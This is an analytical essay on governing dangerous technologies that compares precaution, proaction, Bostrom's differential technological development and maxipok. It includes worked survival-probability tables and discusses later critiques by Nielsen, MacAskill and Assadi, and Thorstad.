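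He had given a better answer in 2000. He dismissed bans for much the same reasons as Joy's other opponents, then argued that open societies should speed up their research and concentrate on protection, including defences against hostile nanomachines and faster ways to disable engineered pathogens. Kurzweil (2004) made the same case in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*. He expected "police" nanobots to fight runaway ones, and wanted society to give its highest priority to keeping defences at least a step ahead of misuse. His evidence was that people had largely controlled software viruses because knowledge of how they worked was widely available.

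This is close to the second half of Bostrom's proposal, which calls for speeding up protection. Kurzweil and More both wanted defences to come first, but none of the proactionary principle's ten components includes this, so a government could follow the principle fully without funding any defences.

### Fuller's version

Steve Fuller, the sociologist who called Bostrom's outlook "precautionary rather than proactionary", took proaction much further than More, who wanted people to count the benefits of new technology alongside the risks. Fuller thinks the disasters themselves can be useful.

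Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist who spent the Cold War planning for life after a nuclear war. In his 2015 essay for the IEET, Fuller argued that a catastrophe is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it, and that severe disruption gives people a chance to pursue ideals that ordinary politics would block. He concluded that people should imagine that some of the worst has already happened and redesign society so that it could carry on. They would keep the resulting inventions even if the disaster never came. Fuller's main example is the internet, which he says the US military developed to keep communications working during a nuclear attack. RAND did study networks that could survive an attack, but the people who built the internet's forerunner mainly wanted to share computers.

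Fuller also has a political programme, which *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes as a "proactionary welfare state" that would reward citizens for taking risks and protect them if the risks went badly. Max More wanted courts and insurers to do this, but Fuller would give the role to the state, partly to keep it away from companies that care only about profit.

The obvious reply is Bostrom's point that nobody would be left to learn from an existential disaster. In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) distinguished local harm from global ruin. He agreed that regulators should often let people make harmful mistakes and learn from them, but thought the risk of ruin called for a different approach. Kahn's method also depends on survivors, since he was planning for a war that would kill between a quarter and a half of the world's population and leave the rest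 to rebuild.

Fuller answered in a 2016 essay for the IEET that humans are not powerful enough to make a weapon that would annihilate all of humanity, and not too weak to recover from their mistakes. If that is true, the reply fails, and most of the worry about existential risk is unfounded. But he offered little support for the claim. It may well be true of nuclear weapons, but people feared replicators and superintelligence because these could keep doing harm after the initial disaster. Fuller also admitted at the end of the 2015 essay that people who don't survive a great technological change might not share the survivors' good opinion of it.

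More's reply to Wood was less sweeping. He said that a presumption in favour of innovation did not rule out safety measures, and that he had recommended several for AI, including holding its makers liable for damage. He objected to a central regulator, which he expected to become obstructive or fall under the industry's influence. In the article Wood was answering, More had listed eight things, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, that must all be true for AI to destroy humanity. If each has an even chance and they are independent, the chance of all eight is about 0.4%. Wood replied that there are many routes to catastrophe, so their chances should be added. Ten separate routes at 0.4% each come to nearly 4%. More agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but still thought a list of necessary conditions was mostly the right way to judge the single scenario he had been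 discussing. Proactionaries allow restriction only where the probability of harm is significant, so these estimates matter a good deal to them.

### Whether the two principles conflict

Holbrook and Briggle doubt that precaution and proaction are opposites. They place both on a scale of how much people should know before acting. A caricature of proaction, which requires no knowledge, sits at one end, and a caricature of precaution, which requires complete certainty, sits at the other. Nobody serious holds either extreme position. Max More accepts that some restrictions are justified, and many defenders of precaution agree that regulation has its own risks, so two officials could start from different principles and write much the same rule.

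They also suggest, more cynically, that people choose the principle that suits what they already want. In their example, the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking for gas and proactionary about wind and solar power. An environmentalist and an investor could both claim to be avoiding the worst outcome of fracking, if the environmentalist means pollution and the investor means a poor return.

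This is persuasive for fracking, where people can drill some wells, measure the results and move along the scale as they learn. It is less persuasive for a machine that nobody has built. When there is almost no evidence on either side, whoever has the burden of proof loses, so the starting presumption decides the outcome. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) treats that presumption as the crucial issue for AI policy, though it grants that many hybrid approaches lie between the two principles.

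Holbrook and Briggle prefer to replace "burden of proof" with "burden of risk", which covers who should reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which harms, and who should repair them. With a self-replicating machine, everyone would bear the harm and perhaps nobody could repair it, so the remaining question is who must reduce the uncertainty before anyone builds one. If the developers must do this, as the Wingspread group would have said, then More would have to concede the point he cared about most.

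## The case for changing the order in which technologies arrive

Under both precaution and proaction, officials consider one technology at a time and decide whether it may go ahead. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that they compare several technologies and decide which should come first, an idea he covered in five paragraphs near the end of *Existential Risks*.

### The argument

Bostrom's reasoning has four steps:

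1. If a feasible technology could make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it whatever the law says.
2. No government can make a ban completely watertight, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal.
3. People can still affect how fast each technology develops, and possibly the order in which technologies arrive.
4. Policy should therefore aim at the order.

He limited the claim about bans to "today's world", which has many independent powers and fairly little surveillance, and to technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. He also thought that imperfectly enforced rules were good enough for some purposes. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals still works if a few people break it, because the damage depends on the total amount released, but a ban on machines that copy themselves outdoors fails after a single release.

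Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this too dismissive of bans. He points out that the locks on his house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also doubts that large profits make a technology unstoppable, because how much money a technology can make depends partly on what the public will tolerate. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, did not end the industry, but they plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

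The comparison with locks works less well for a replicator, because a household survives a burglary, while a single breach of a ban on replicators could do far more harm. That danger is a reason not to rely on a ban forever, but a ban that fails after several years is still useful if a defence arrives first. Bostrom needs to read the argument this way too, because he wants people to slow dangerous technologies, and a temporary ban is one way to do it.

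It is less clear why people could slow a technology they cannot stop, since the competition that would defeat a ban would also push against a delay. Bostrom himself noted that less scrupulous countries may carry on, and that bargaining may make it impossible to pay all of them to join a treaty, even one that would benefit everybody. He added that how much "we" can change depends on who "we" refers to.

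Under this proposal, a delay has to last only until the defence is ready. Slowing a weapon takes the cooperation of nearly everyone who could build it, but a single government can pay for a defence on its own, so the proposal can partly succeed even where restraint fails.

### The definition and the examples

Bostrom defined differential technological development as an attempt to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while bringing beneficial ones into use sooner, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous.

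In nanotechnology, he wanted defence systems in place before offensive capabilities reached "many independent powers". On this account, the danger comes when the weapon spreads, which may be some time after somebody first builds it. Once many people share a secret, it is extremely hard to stop it spreading. This isn't always so. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, a company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has used that monopoly since 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need more than a decade to catch up.

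In biotechnology, differential technological development means speeding up vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, while delaying biological weapons and the means of delivering them for as long as possible. Bostrom noted elsewhere in the paper that genetic medicine will bring better cures and vaccines, but that nothing guarantees they will keep pace with the weapons.

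Some advances help attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom called these neutral for security, though they might still help against natural hazards or have unrelated benefits. He made an exception for countries "we identify as responsible". He thought neutral advances by these countries were good because they would increase "our" technological superiority over potential enemies.

This is the weakest part of the passage. Nearly every government considers itself responsible, so two rivals who followed the advice would each hurry the same technologies to stay ahead. Earlier in the paper, Bostrom warned that states with nanotechnology might fall into an arms race even if defences against small attacks came first. Each side would have strong reasons to build more weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first.

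He also wanted to speed up a few technologies that might reduce many risks at once, including information technology, methods of making people more intelligent, surveillance and even superintelligence.

### What Bostrom shared with each side

In a footnote, Bostrom endorsed one part of the precautionary principle, which he called its "core wisdom." He reasoned that people have to act on the risks as they currently understand them, so if they do not know whether something is dangerous, they should treat it as a risk. Governments may therefore pay to guard against a replicator before anyone has shown that one is possible. Under More's proportionality component, by contrast, restrictions have to wait until someone can show that the harm is significantly probable.

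Bostrom rejected stronger versions of the precautionary principle, especially rules about who bears the burden of proof, which he said could easily become "unreasonably simplistic". He is probably right that no single rule suits every case. But an official who tried to follow his proposal would soon have to decide which technologies are dangerous enough to slow, and Bostrom, unlike the Wingspread group and More, did not say how strong the evidence must be.

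He shared the Extropians' belief that humanity cannot do without technological progress. He wrote that humanity would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster without technology, since he counted a permanent halt to progress as one. He also argued, more practically, that people need technology to deal with natural dangers. For example, he thought that a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting an asteroid if astronomers detected it in time.

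Nielsen points out that the approach assumes that "the cure for technology is more technology". It therefore gives more power to the people who build technology, which Nielsen thinks makes its supporters very similar to people who want almost no limits on progress. Joy hoped instead that people would learn to want less. Bostrom listed peace, international cooperation and democratic traditions among the things worth promoting, but he thought that a million dollars spent on world peace would be "a drop in the ocean", while the same sum could transform research on existential risk.

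### Restraint in the proposal

According to Nielsen, people often shorten the definition to something like "work on defensive technologies in preference to offensive". The short version leaves out slowing dangerous technologies, which is the hardest part of the proposal to carry out. Bostrom included that part, and in the section just before the definition he described how far he would go to slow them.

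Suppose a leading laboratory has just built the first general-purpose assembler. Experts can already tell that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence. Designs for the replicators may be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers of their own. Bostrom argued that the only option then is to stop assemblers from spreading until somebody has deployed a defence.

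Bostrom did not think this required a ban on assemblers. Regulation would have to limit their uses "temporarily but effectively", with thorough monitoring. The countries in the scheme would first try to persuade the others to join. If persuasion failed, they would threaten force and then use it, even against a country that had not attacked anyone. He argued that a decision to develop the technology without adequate regulation was an "act of aggression", because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the attackers should use no more force than necessary and perhaps compensate the population afterwards, since most people there would have had little or no part in the decision.

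Joy wanted inspections that More had found terrifying, and Bostrom was prepared to go to war. In this respect Bostrom's position is harsher than Joy's, which it is supposed to moderate. However, he reserved force for an extreme case and wanted the controls to end when the defence was ready, whereas Joy's limits had no such end point. Bostrom also wanted to promote surveillance, partly because it would make regulation easier to enforce. This would raise worries about dictatorship, which he hoped to address through two-way transparency, under which citizens could also watch the agencies that watched them.

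His own objection to bans also applies to the temporary controls. If a single breach can be fatal, a fatal breach could come in the second year of a ten-year scheme. The controls have to hold for less time than a ban, but how much this helps depends on how likely a disaster is in each year.

### A worked example

Bostrom gave no figures for the period of vulnerability, but a hypothetical example shows why its length matters. Suppose a weapon arrives in year 10, an adequate defence arrives in year 20, and each year in between carries a 3% chance of an existential disaster. The chance of getting through one such year is 0.97, so the chance of getting through all ten is 0.97^10, or about 74%.

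Now suppose people delay the weapon by three years and bring the defence forward by four. The weapon arrives in year 13 and the defence in year 16, so only three dangerous years remain. The chance of survival is 0.97^3, or about 91%.

In general, if the weapon arrives in year W, the defence in year D, and the yearly risk is p, the chance of survival is (1 − p)^(D − W). If the defence comes first, there are no dangerous years and the chance is 100%. Other policies give these results:

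| Policy | Weapon | Defence | Dangerous years | Yearly risk | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 3% | 74% |
| Delay the weapon by 3 years | Year 13 | Year 20 | 7 | 3% | 81% |
| Hasten the defence by 4 years | Year 10 | Year 16 | 6 | 3% | 83% |
| Do both | Year 13 | Year 16 | 3 | 3% | 91% |
| Delay both by 5 years | Year 15 | Year 25 | 10 | 3% | 74% |
| Make both take twice as long | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 | 3% | 54% |
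| Make both arrive in half the time | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 3% | 86% |
| Control access to the weapon | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 1% | 90% |

Delaying a weapon by a year is as valuable as developing the defence against it a year sooner, so people should do whichever is easier. Delaying both by the same number of years only postpones the danger.

A general slowdown is harmful if it lengthens every project in proportion. When everything takes twice as long, the dangerous period also doubles, and the chance of survival falls to 54%. By the same logic, speeding everything up would help, which is a better argument for proaction than most of those More gave. Both conclusions assume that the risk per calendar year stays the same however fast the rest of society changes, and nobody knows whether that is true.

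The last row of the table shows that imperfect bans can greatly improve the chance of survival, even where a single breach would be fatal by Bostrom's standard. Controls that prevent only two-thirds of the yearly risk raise that chance to 90%, almost as much as moving the two dates seven years closer together.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- **The yearly risk stays the same.** It would more likely rise as more groups got the weapon. If it started at 1% and went up by one percentage point a year, the chance of surviving a ten-year gap would be about 57%, and a five-year gap 86%. The later years are the worst, so halving the gap would remove about two-thirds of the danger.
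- **The defence works perfectly from the day it arrives.** Suppose instead that it leaves a risk of 0.5% a year. The chance of surviving the following century is then only about 61%, even if the gap was zero. A better defence might be worth waiting for.
- **People can move the dates separately.** If the research that hastens the defence by four years also hastens the weapon by four years, the gap is still ten years.
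- **Survival is the only thing that counts.** People who delay a weapon may also delay a medical treatment that depends on the same knowledge, and the patients who die waiting for it do not appear in the sum.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Nielsen credits Bostrom with the term but not the concept, most of which nanotechnologists had worked out by 2000. Bostrom took the name "active shield", for a worldwide defence against replicators, from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler used it to mean a defensive system with built-in limits that prevent its use for attack. His plan to gain time for such defences through regulation was already differential development, applied to one technology.

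According to Freitas and Merkle, *Engines of Creation* was also the first work to discuss safeguards for developing self-replicating molecular machines. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents and Abuse* describes one of Drexler's schemes, which would divide nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, special-purpose manufacturing systems could make it cheaply and in large numbers. People who wanted the products would then have no reason to break the safety rules. The scheme therefore addresses the demand that Bostrom thought would defeat a ban.

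The Foresight Institute's voluntary guidelines dealt mainly with accidents. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation*, describes nano-engineers' proposals for industry standards requiring nanomachines to limit their own replication. Bostrom cited another safeguard from the guidelines, which was to design machines so that almost any mutation would make them stop working. Such rules make a technology safer as it develops, but anyone who wants to cause harm can ignore them.

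Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained relinquishment". He rejected Joy's view that people should give up whole fields, but accepted that they should give up particular dangerous lines of work, such as building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. This is narrower than a ban on nanotechnology, and it can be permanent. Bostrom would slow a wider range of technologies so that others could arrive first.

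Bostrom had tried out several of the arguments in a piece of fiction, *The World in 2050* (Bostrom, 2000). In it, three guests on a broadcast discuss a world that has nanotechnology but no defence against replicators, where a global surveillance network keeps assemblers out of the wrong hands. One guest, a chief executive, agrees that governments must limit access until they have reliable defences, but wants compensation for the countries they exclude. She would also like a moratorium on some artificial intelligence research. A technology editor is willing to hold some developments back temporarily. A philosopher, who speaks last, thinks that slowing down would increase the danger, because people need greater-than-human intelligence to build the defences.

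Reading any of the guests as Bostrom would be a mistake. In a message that August, he explained that he had assumed global surveillance because it was a convenient and reasonably realistic setting for a wide range of ideas. But in the 2002 paper he recommends both the chief executive's temporary limits and the philosopher's aim of getting superintelligence early, which are rival opinions in the dialogue.

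In 2002, Bostrom mainly generalized an existing idea. Drexler and the Foresight Institute had been thinking about how to introduce nanotechnology safely. Bostrom made the order of arrival a rule for all technologies, so that a government could use it to compare a vaccine with a virus, or one whole field with another.

### Later wordings

Bostrom soon paid more attention to how hard such comparisons are. *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) uses the printing press as an example. Printing helped bring about the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and a few centuries later publishers used an improved version of it to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. He thought such cases might make people more modest about long-range prediction and more attentive to the technologies that a new one would make possible. *Technological revolutions* (2007) again discussed how unpredictable the long-term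 effects are, and added that it is unclear how much control people have over them. Both difficulties apply to his own proposal, since putting technologies in a good order requires some idea of what they will lead to.

Bostrom nevertheless kept the proposal, and restated it more fully in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and in a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen quotes the 2019 wording and calls it similar to the original but slightly more elaborate. In that version, the technologies to slow are those that "raise the level of existential risk", and the risks that beneficial technologies should reduce now include those from nature.

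The later definition also replaces "implementation" with "development", so restraint could begin much earlier. Under the 2002 definition, a laboratory might study a dangerous technology freely as long as nobody put it to use. To slow its development, governments would have to interfere with the research. But somebody may use the technology once the research is finished, whatever the rules say, so the later wording is probably more realistic.

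*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm), but a black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. The order of drawing matters little if the colours are fixed. A comment in an online discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, proposes that each ball drawn can change the colour of those still in the urn. For example, a century of medical advances has lowered the risk of a pandemic caused by people. Order then matters because the same virus is less dangerous in a world that already has the vaccine.

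In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) made the idea more practical by starting from one specific risk and asking how to change the timing of the technologies that affect it. They would delay or halt those that increase the risk and advance three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies protect people from the dangerous technology, safety technologies make it less harmful, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Including substitutes brings the proposal closer to the active form of precaution, which Bostrom's examples had not covered. The campaigners in Denton who pointed to a safer way of making copper wire were recommending a substitute.

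### The technological completion conjecture

A common worry about all these versions is that steering technology is futile. *Differential technological development*, a 2020 summary of existing writings on the subject, describes this as the worry that somebody will eventually develop any feasible technology. Bostrom largely accepted the premise and used it to argue for caring about the order in which technologies arrive.

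Bostrom (2009) called the premise the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*, which he had circulated in draft since 2007. The conjecture holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. It would cover a capability such as crossing an ocean by air, but not a particular design of aircraft.

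His reason was that neglecting a capability only delays it. Funders can get one capability sooner by funding it instead of another. But improvements in instruments and general knowledge keep making the neglected capability easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches it by another route.

Bostrom identified two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult for people ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere. He allowed that someone could find the general idea plausible without believing it strictly true. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important" and "basic" and extends the conjecture to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow.

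If the conjecture is true, relinquishment can only postpone a dangerous capability. People can still influence when it arrives, what they have in place by then, and whether anyone uses it. Bostrom thought the results might depend on the order in which technologies are developed, the laws and customs of the time, people's choices, and luck.

The case for ordering requires only that a particular weapon will probably arrive and that a defence could arrive first, which is a weaker claim than this conjecture. Relinquishment could still be worthwhile if the conjecture is true, because the conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will arrive. If a ban delayed a weapon by five hundred years, few people would think the ban had failed just because somebody eventually built the weapon.

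The conjecture also covers only technologies that are possible, and an adequate defence may not be possible. The philosopher in Bostrom's dialogue says that a shield against replicators must cover the land, the sea and the air, leave living things alone, and work 100% of the time. If nobody can build one, the period of vulnerability never ends. At a risk of 3% a year, the chance of surviving the first century after the weapon arrives is below 5%, and speeding up defensive research would not improve it. People could only delay the weapon, or control its use for as long as they were able.

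## Maxipok, the rule for comparing policies

A government that delays a weapon may also delay a cure, so it has to decide how much delay the extra safety is worth. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom offered a rule for such decisions called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An outcome counts as okay if humanity escapes existential disaster.

He meant it for people who act out of concern for humanity as a whole. He also said it was at best a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims besides preventing such a disaster. He thought it would help them set priorities. People like causes that make them feel good, and existential risks offer little of that feeling because they are abstract and nobody is suffering from them yet.

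An outcome can be "okay" even if it includes a disaster, as long as humanity could recover from it. A history with ten years of a Nazi-style empire could still be okay, and under maxipok it would then count as much as a peaceful one.

### Maximin and expected value

Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, which ranks actions by their worst possible outcomes. He objected to maximin because nobody can remove existential risk completely. For example, some physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a more stable, lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If one began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, it could arrive at any moment.

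Extinction is therefore the worst possible outcome of every action. Maximin can then rank actions only by how much good they would do if extinction were about to happen, so Bostrom concluded that under maximin everyone should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". This argument defeats maximin as a general rule, but not Gardiner's restricted version, which excludes threats that are merely conceivable.

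Maxipok also differs from maximising expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of a future worth 100 points, and another gives an 89% chance of a future worth 150. Otherwise, humanity goes extinct, which is worth nothing. The expected values are 90 and 133.5, so the second policy is much better by that measure. Under maxipok the first is better, because it gives a higher chance of avoiding extinction.

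Maxipok is easier to use than expected value, since people don't have to agree on how good each future would be. The two give the same answer if all okay futures are about equally good and all disasters are about equally bad. If not, anyone using maxipok has to show that the differences are too small to change the answer.

### *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom made the main argument for giving existential risk so much weight a year later, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed it contains about ten trillion stars and made separate estimates for biological people and for people whose minds run on computers. For the second estimate, he divided the computing power a star might supply (10^42 operations a second) by that of a human brain (10^17).

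| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People per star at any one time | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| People in the supercluster at any one time | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives lost per second of delay, according to Bostrom | Over 10^13 | About 10^29 |
| The same, recalculated for lives of 100 years | 3.2 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^28 |

A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the biological figure is right and the other is about three times too high. The error doesn't affect the argument, which only needs the numbers to be huge.

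Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. He reached this conclusion even though a loss of over ten trillion lives for each second of delay seems to favor the greatest possible speed. People can affect the date of settlement by years or decades, but galaxies last for billions of years. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

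That figure is also correct on his assumptions. If the settled future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, 1% of it is 10 million years. The exact answer is a little higher if survival is uncertain. For example, raising the chance of survival from 75% to 76% would justify a delay of about 13 million years. A cut in risk of about two-millionths of a percentage point would justify a 20-year delay.

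Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", a stronger claim than his 2002 version of maxipok. He was also arguing against developing technology at full speed, although he wanted the new technologies as much as Max More did.

The argument depends on valuing a life in the distant future as much as one today. Bostrom thought the loss from delay would still be enormous if people discounted future lives somewhat, but the comparison between delay and risk is more sensitive to the discount. At 1% a year, the whole future is worth about as much as its first hundred years would be without discounting. Reducing risk by one percentage point is then worth about one year of delay instead of 10 million. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, but governments and economists often use it.

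### Which outcomes are not okay

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four groups:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly.
- **Crunches:** people survive but can never develop a posthuman civilisation. For example, civilisation collapses and cannot recover because earlier generations have used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman civilisation develops but achieves only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable, perhaps because one mind takes control and keeps everyone else out.
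- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses nearly everything people value.

A permanent end to technological progress is a crunch, so a ban that causes one fails under maxipok, even if everyone lives in peace and comfort afterward.

This rules out fewer bans than it seems to, because the definition requires a drastic loss of potential, and a permanent ban on a single device need not cause one. The rule would probably allow Kurzweil's proposal to give up machines that replicate outdoors, but probably not a proposal to give up most of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

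The loss must also be permanent. If later generations can repeal a ban, it is only a delay, and by the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, a delay loses little of the future's value. A thousand-year ban would use up a millionth of a billion-year future. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic should accept such a ban for a tiny improvement in the odds, provided that people can still lift it at the end.

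The danger is a ban that nobody can lift. Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement taking over the world and using advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent any revolt. The temporary controls he favoured would also rely on surveillance, so they carry some risk of becoming permanent. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but said people should examine them more closely if progress slowed substantially, as it would under the policies he was recommending.

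### Three policies compared

The table below compares a permanent ban on Joy's three fields, development at full speed, and a reordering that delays advanced technology by 20 years while people build defences. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates. The ban carries some risk of extinction because somebody might break it in secret. Reordering carries some risk of arrest, since its controls might never end.

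| | Permanent ban | Full speed | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Permanent technological arrest | 85% | 0% | 5% |
| Okay outcome | 5% | 70% | 80% |
| Worst possible outcome | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Expected deaths among 6 billion people now alive, if the technology ends ageing | At least 5.7 billion | 1.8 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Expected years of life lost per person to extinction, if it does not | 4 | 12 | 6 |

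Reordering ranks first under maxipok, with an 80% chance of an okay outcome. Full speed comes second, and the ban is far behind. The ban scores low entirely because arrest counts as a disaster. If only extinction counted as a disaster, the ban would come first at 90%, ahead of reordering at 85%. People may therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about the ban, only because they define "okay" differently.

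The three policies tie under maximin because each could end in extinction. Breaking the tie as Bostrom suggested would mean choosing the policy people would enjoy most before extinction. The ban could rank first under maximin only if its risk of extinction were too remote to take seriously.

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now. In a footnote, Bostrom gave the world's death rate as 150,000 people a day. At that rate, about 1.1 billion people would die during a 20-year delay in advanced technology, and if that technology would have ended ageing, most of those deaths would be due to the delay.

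The fifth row of the table assumes that under full speed the cure arrives at once unless humanity goes extinct. A 30% chance that all 6 billion people die gives 1.8 billion expected deaths. Under reordering, 1.1 billion die while waiting, and the other 4.9 billion have a 20% chance of dying through extinction or arrest, which adds about 1 billion expected deaths. Full speed therefore has slightly fewer expected deaths, although it is twice as likely to end in extinction. Reordering would have fewer if the delay were shorter than about 14 years.

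The ranking changes again if nobody now alive can expect a cure. Everyone would then die within a normal lifespan anyway, and Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person on average. A 30% risk of extinction is therefore an expected loss of 12 years, compared with 6 under reordering and 4 under the ban, so the ban ranks first if we leave aside the technology's other benefits.

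A person-affecting view can thus support either More or Joy, depending on how likely the technology is to end ageing in time. Bostrom noticed this in *Astronomical Waste*. If living people had no real chance of very long lives, he thought, extinction would be a disaster on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, and preventing it would not override every other concern. But he considered it rash to put the chance below about 1%, and a small chance of living for billions of years might be worth a great deal. Someone with a person-affecting view would then have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first. (In 2026 Bostrom applied a calculation of this kind to the timing of superintelligence.)

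Bostrom wrote in the 2002 paper that if a desirable future must include most of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition 80 years later would be a major existential risk. On that definition, slowing technology down could itself cause the disaster that maxipok is supposed to prevent. He called this a "profound axiological problem", a problem about what is valuable, and did not try to solve it.

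### Futures between the best and the worthless

Maxipok also ignores how good an okay future is. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this can make the rule harmful. In their example, small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also be authoritarian and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts.

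They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it. Write b for doing nothing and x for the action. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the gain from acting is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain or loss from changing the future that follows. If the future without a world government is worth 100 points, the first term is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government makes things 4 points worse, but it is still the better choice under maxipok because only the first term counts.

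Bostrom's worldwide controls on nanotechnology raise the same problem. In the table above, reordering has an 80% chance of an okay future and full speed has a 70% chance. If the controls made society permanently less free, and this made the okay future more than 12.5% less valuable than the one under full speed, full speed would have the higher expected value.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok would be safe to use if futures fell into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one extremely good, with almost nothing in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy. As they report, Bostrom himself wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way. They consider three reasons for believing it:

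1. **Good civilisations might converge.** A society that is good enough may keep improving until it is close to the best possible. But an immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.
2. **Value might have a low ceiling.** A hundred billion happy, free people on a healthy planet may already be about as good as things can get, so most surviving civilisations would come close. But suffering seems to have no corresponding floor, so there would still be large differences among the bad futures.
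3. **The best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than the rest.** Any future that missed them would then be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that different groups may control different parts of space. If one group put 30% of all resources to the best use, the future would have about 30% of its possible value.

MacAskill and Assadi dispute another defence of maxipok, that the effects of everything except extinction fade in time. They argue that people could lock in values, institutions or a distribution of power that civilisation would be extremely unlikely ever to change. A sufficiently capable AI could copy itself exactly, check the copies against backups, and enforce the same constitution indefinitely. Star systems may also be easy to defend, so whoever settled them first could keep them. MacAskill and Assadi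 think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Lock-in doesn't have to involve a catastrophe, and they want people to work on delaying or improving the decisions that could cause it, as well as on preventing disaster.

Nick Beckstead made the basic point much earlier, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but argued that many actions can affect it and that Bostrom had given no special reason to choose those that reduce existential risk.

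One reader of *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that it attacked too strong a claim. The reader argued that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false and can only give good answers more or less often than other rules, so a few failures are no reason to drop it. The reader also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, under which most ways of locking in a worse future would leave less than a tenth of the future's possible value. Those outcomes would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already cover them. Another reader thought rival governments could more easily agree not to end the world than agree on which values to make permanent.

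The reply is a fair defence of what Bostrom wrote in 2002. It is a weaker defence of *Astronomical Waste*, which gave existential risk all four of the top priorities. Maxipok may work well for an ordinary choice, such as whether to fund vaccines or asteroid surveys, since neither is likely to change how people govern themselves for the rest of history. It is least reliable for policies that require worldwide control, because these are most likely to both lower existential risk and make the future permanently worse. Slowing a dangerous technology sometimes requires such control, while speeding up a defensive one seldom does.

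### How much is at stake

Bostrom's comparison between risk and delay assumes that a civilisation which avoids disaster now will probably last for a very long time. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high have little reason to assume this, because the same risk may return in every later century.

Suppose that each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries if r is 20%, and of nearly a thousand if r is 0.1%.

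Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The benefit is f × v, whatever the level of risk. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is high, the same fractional cut removes more of it, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century.

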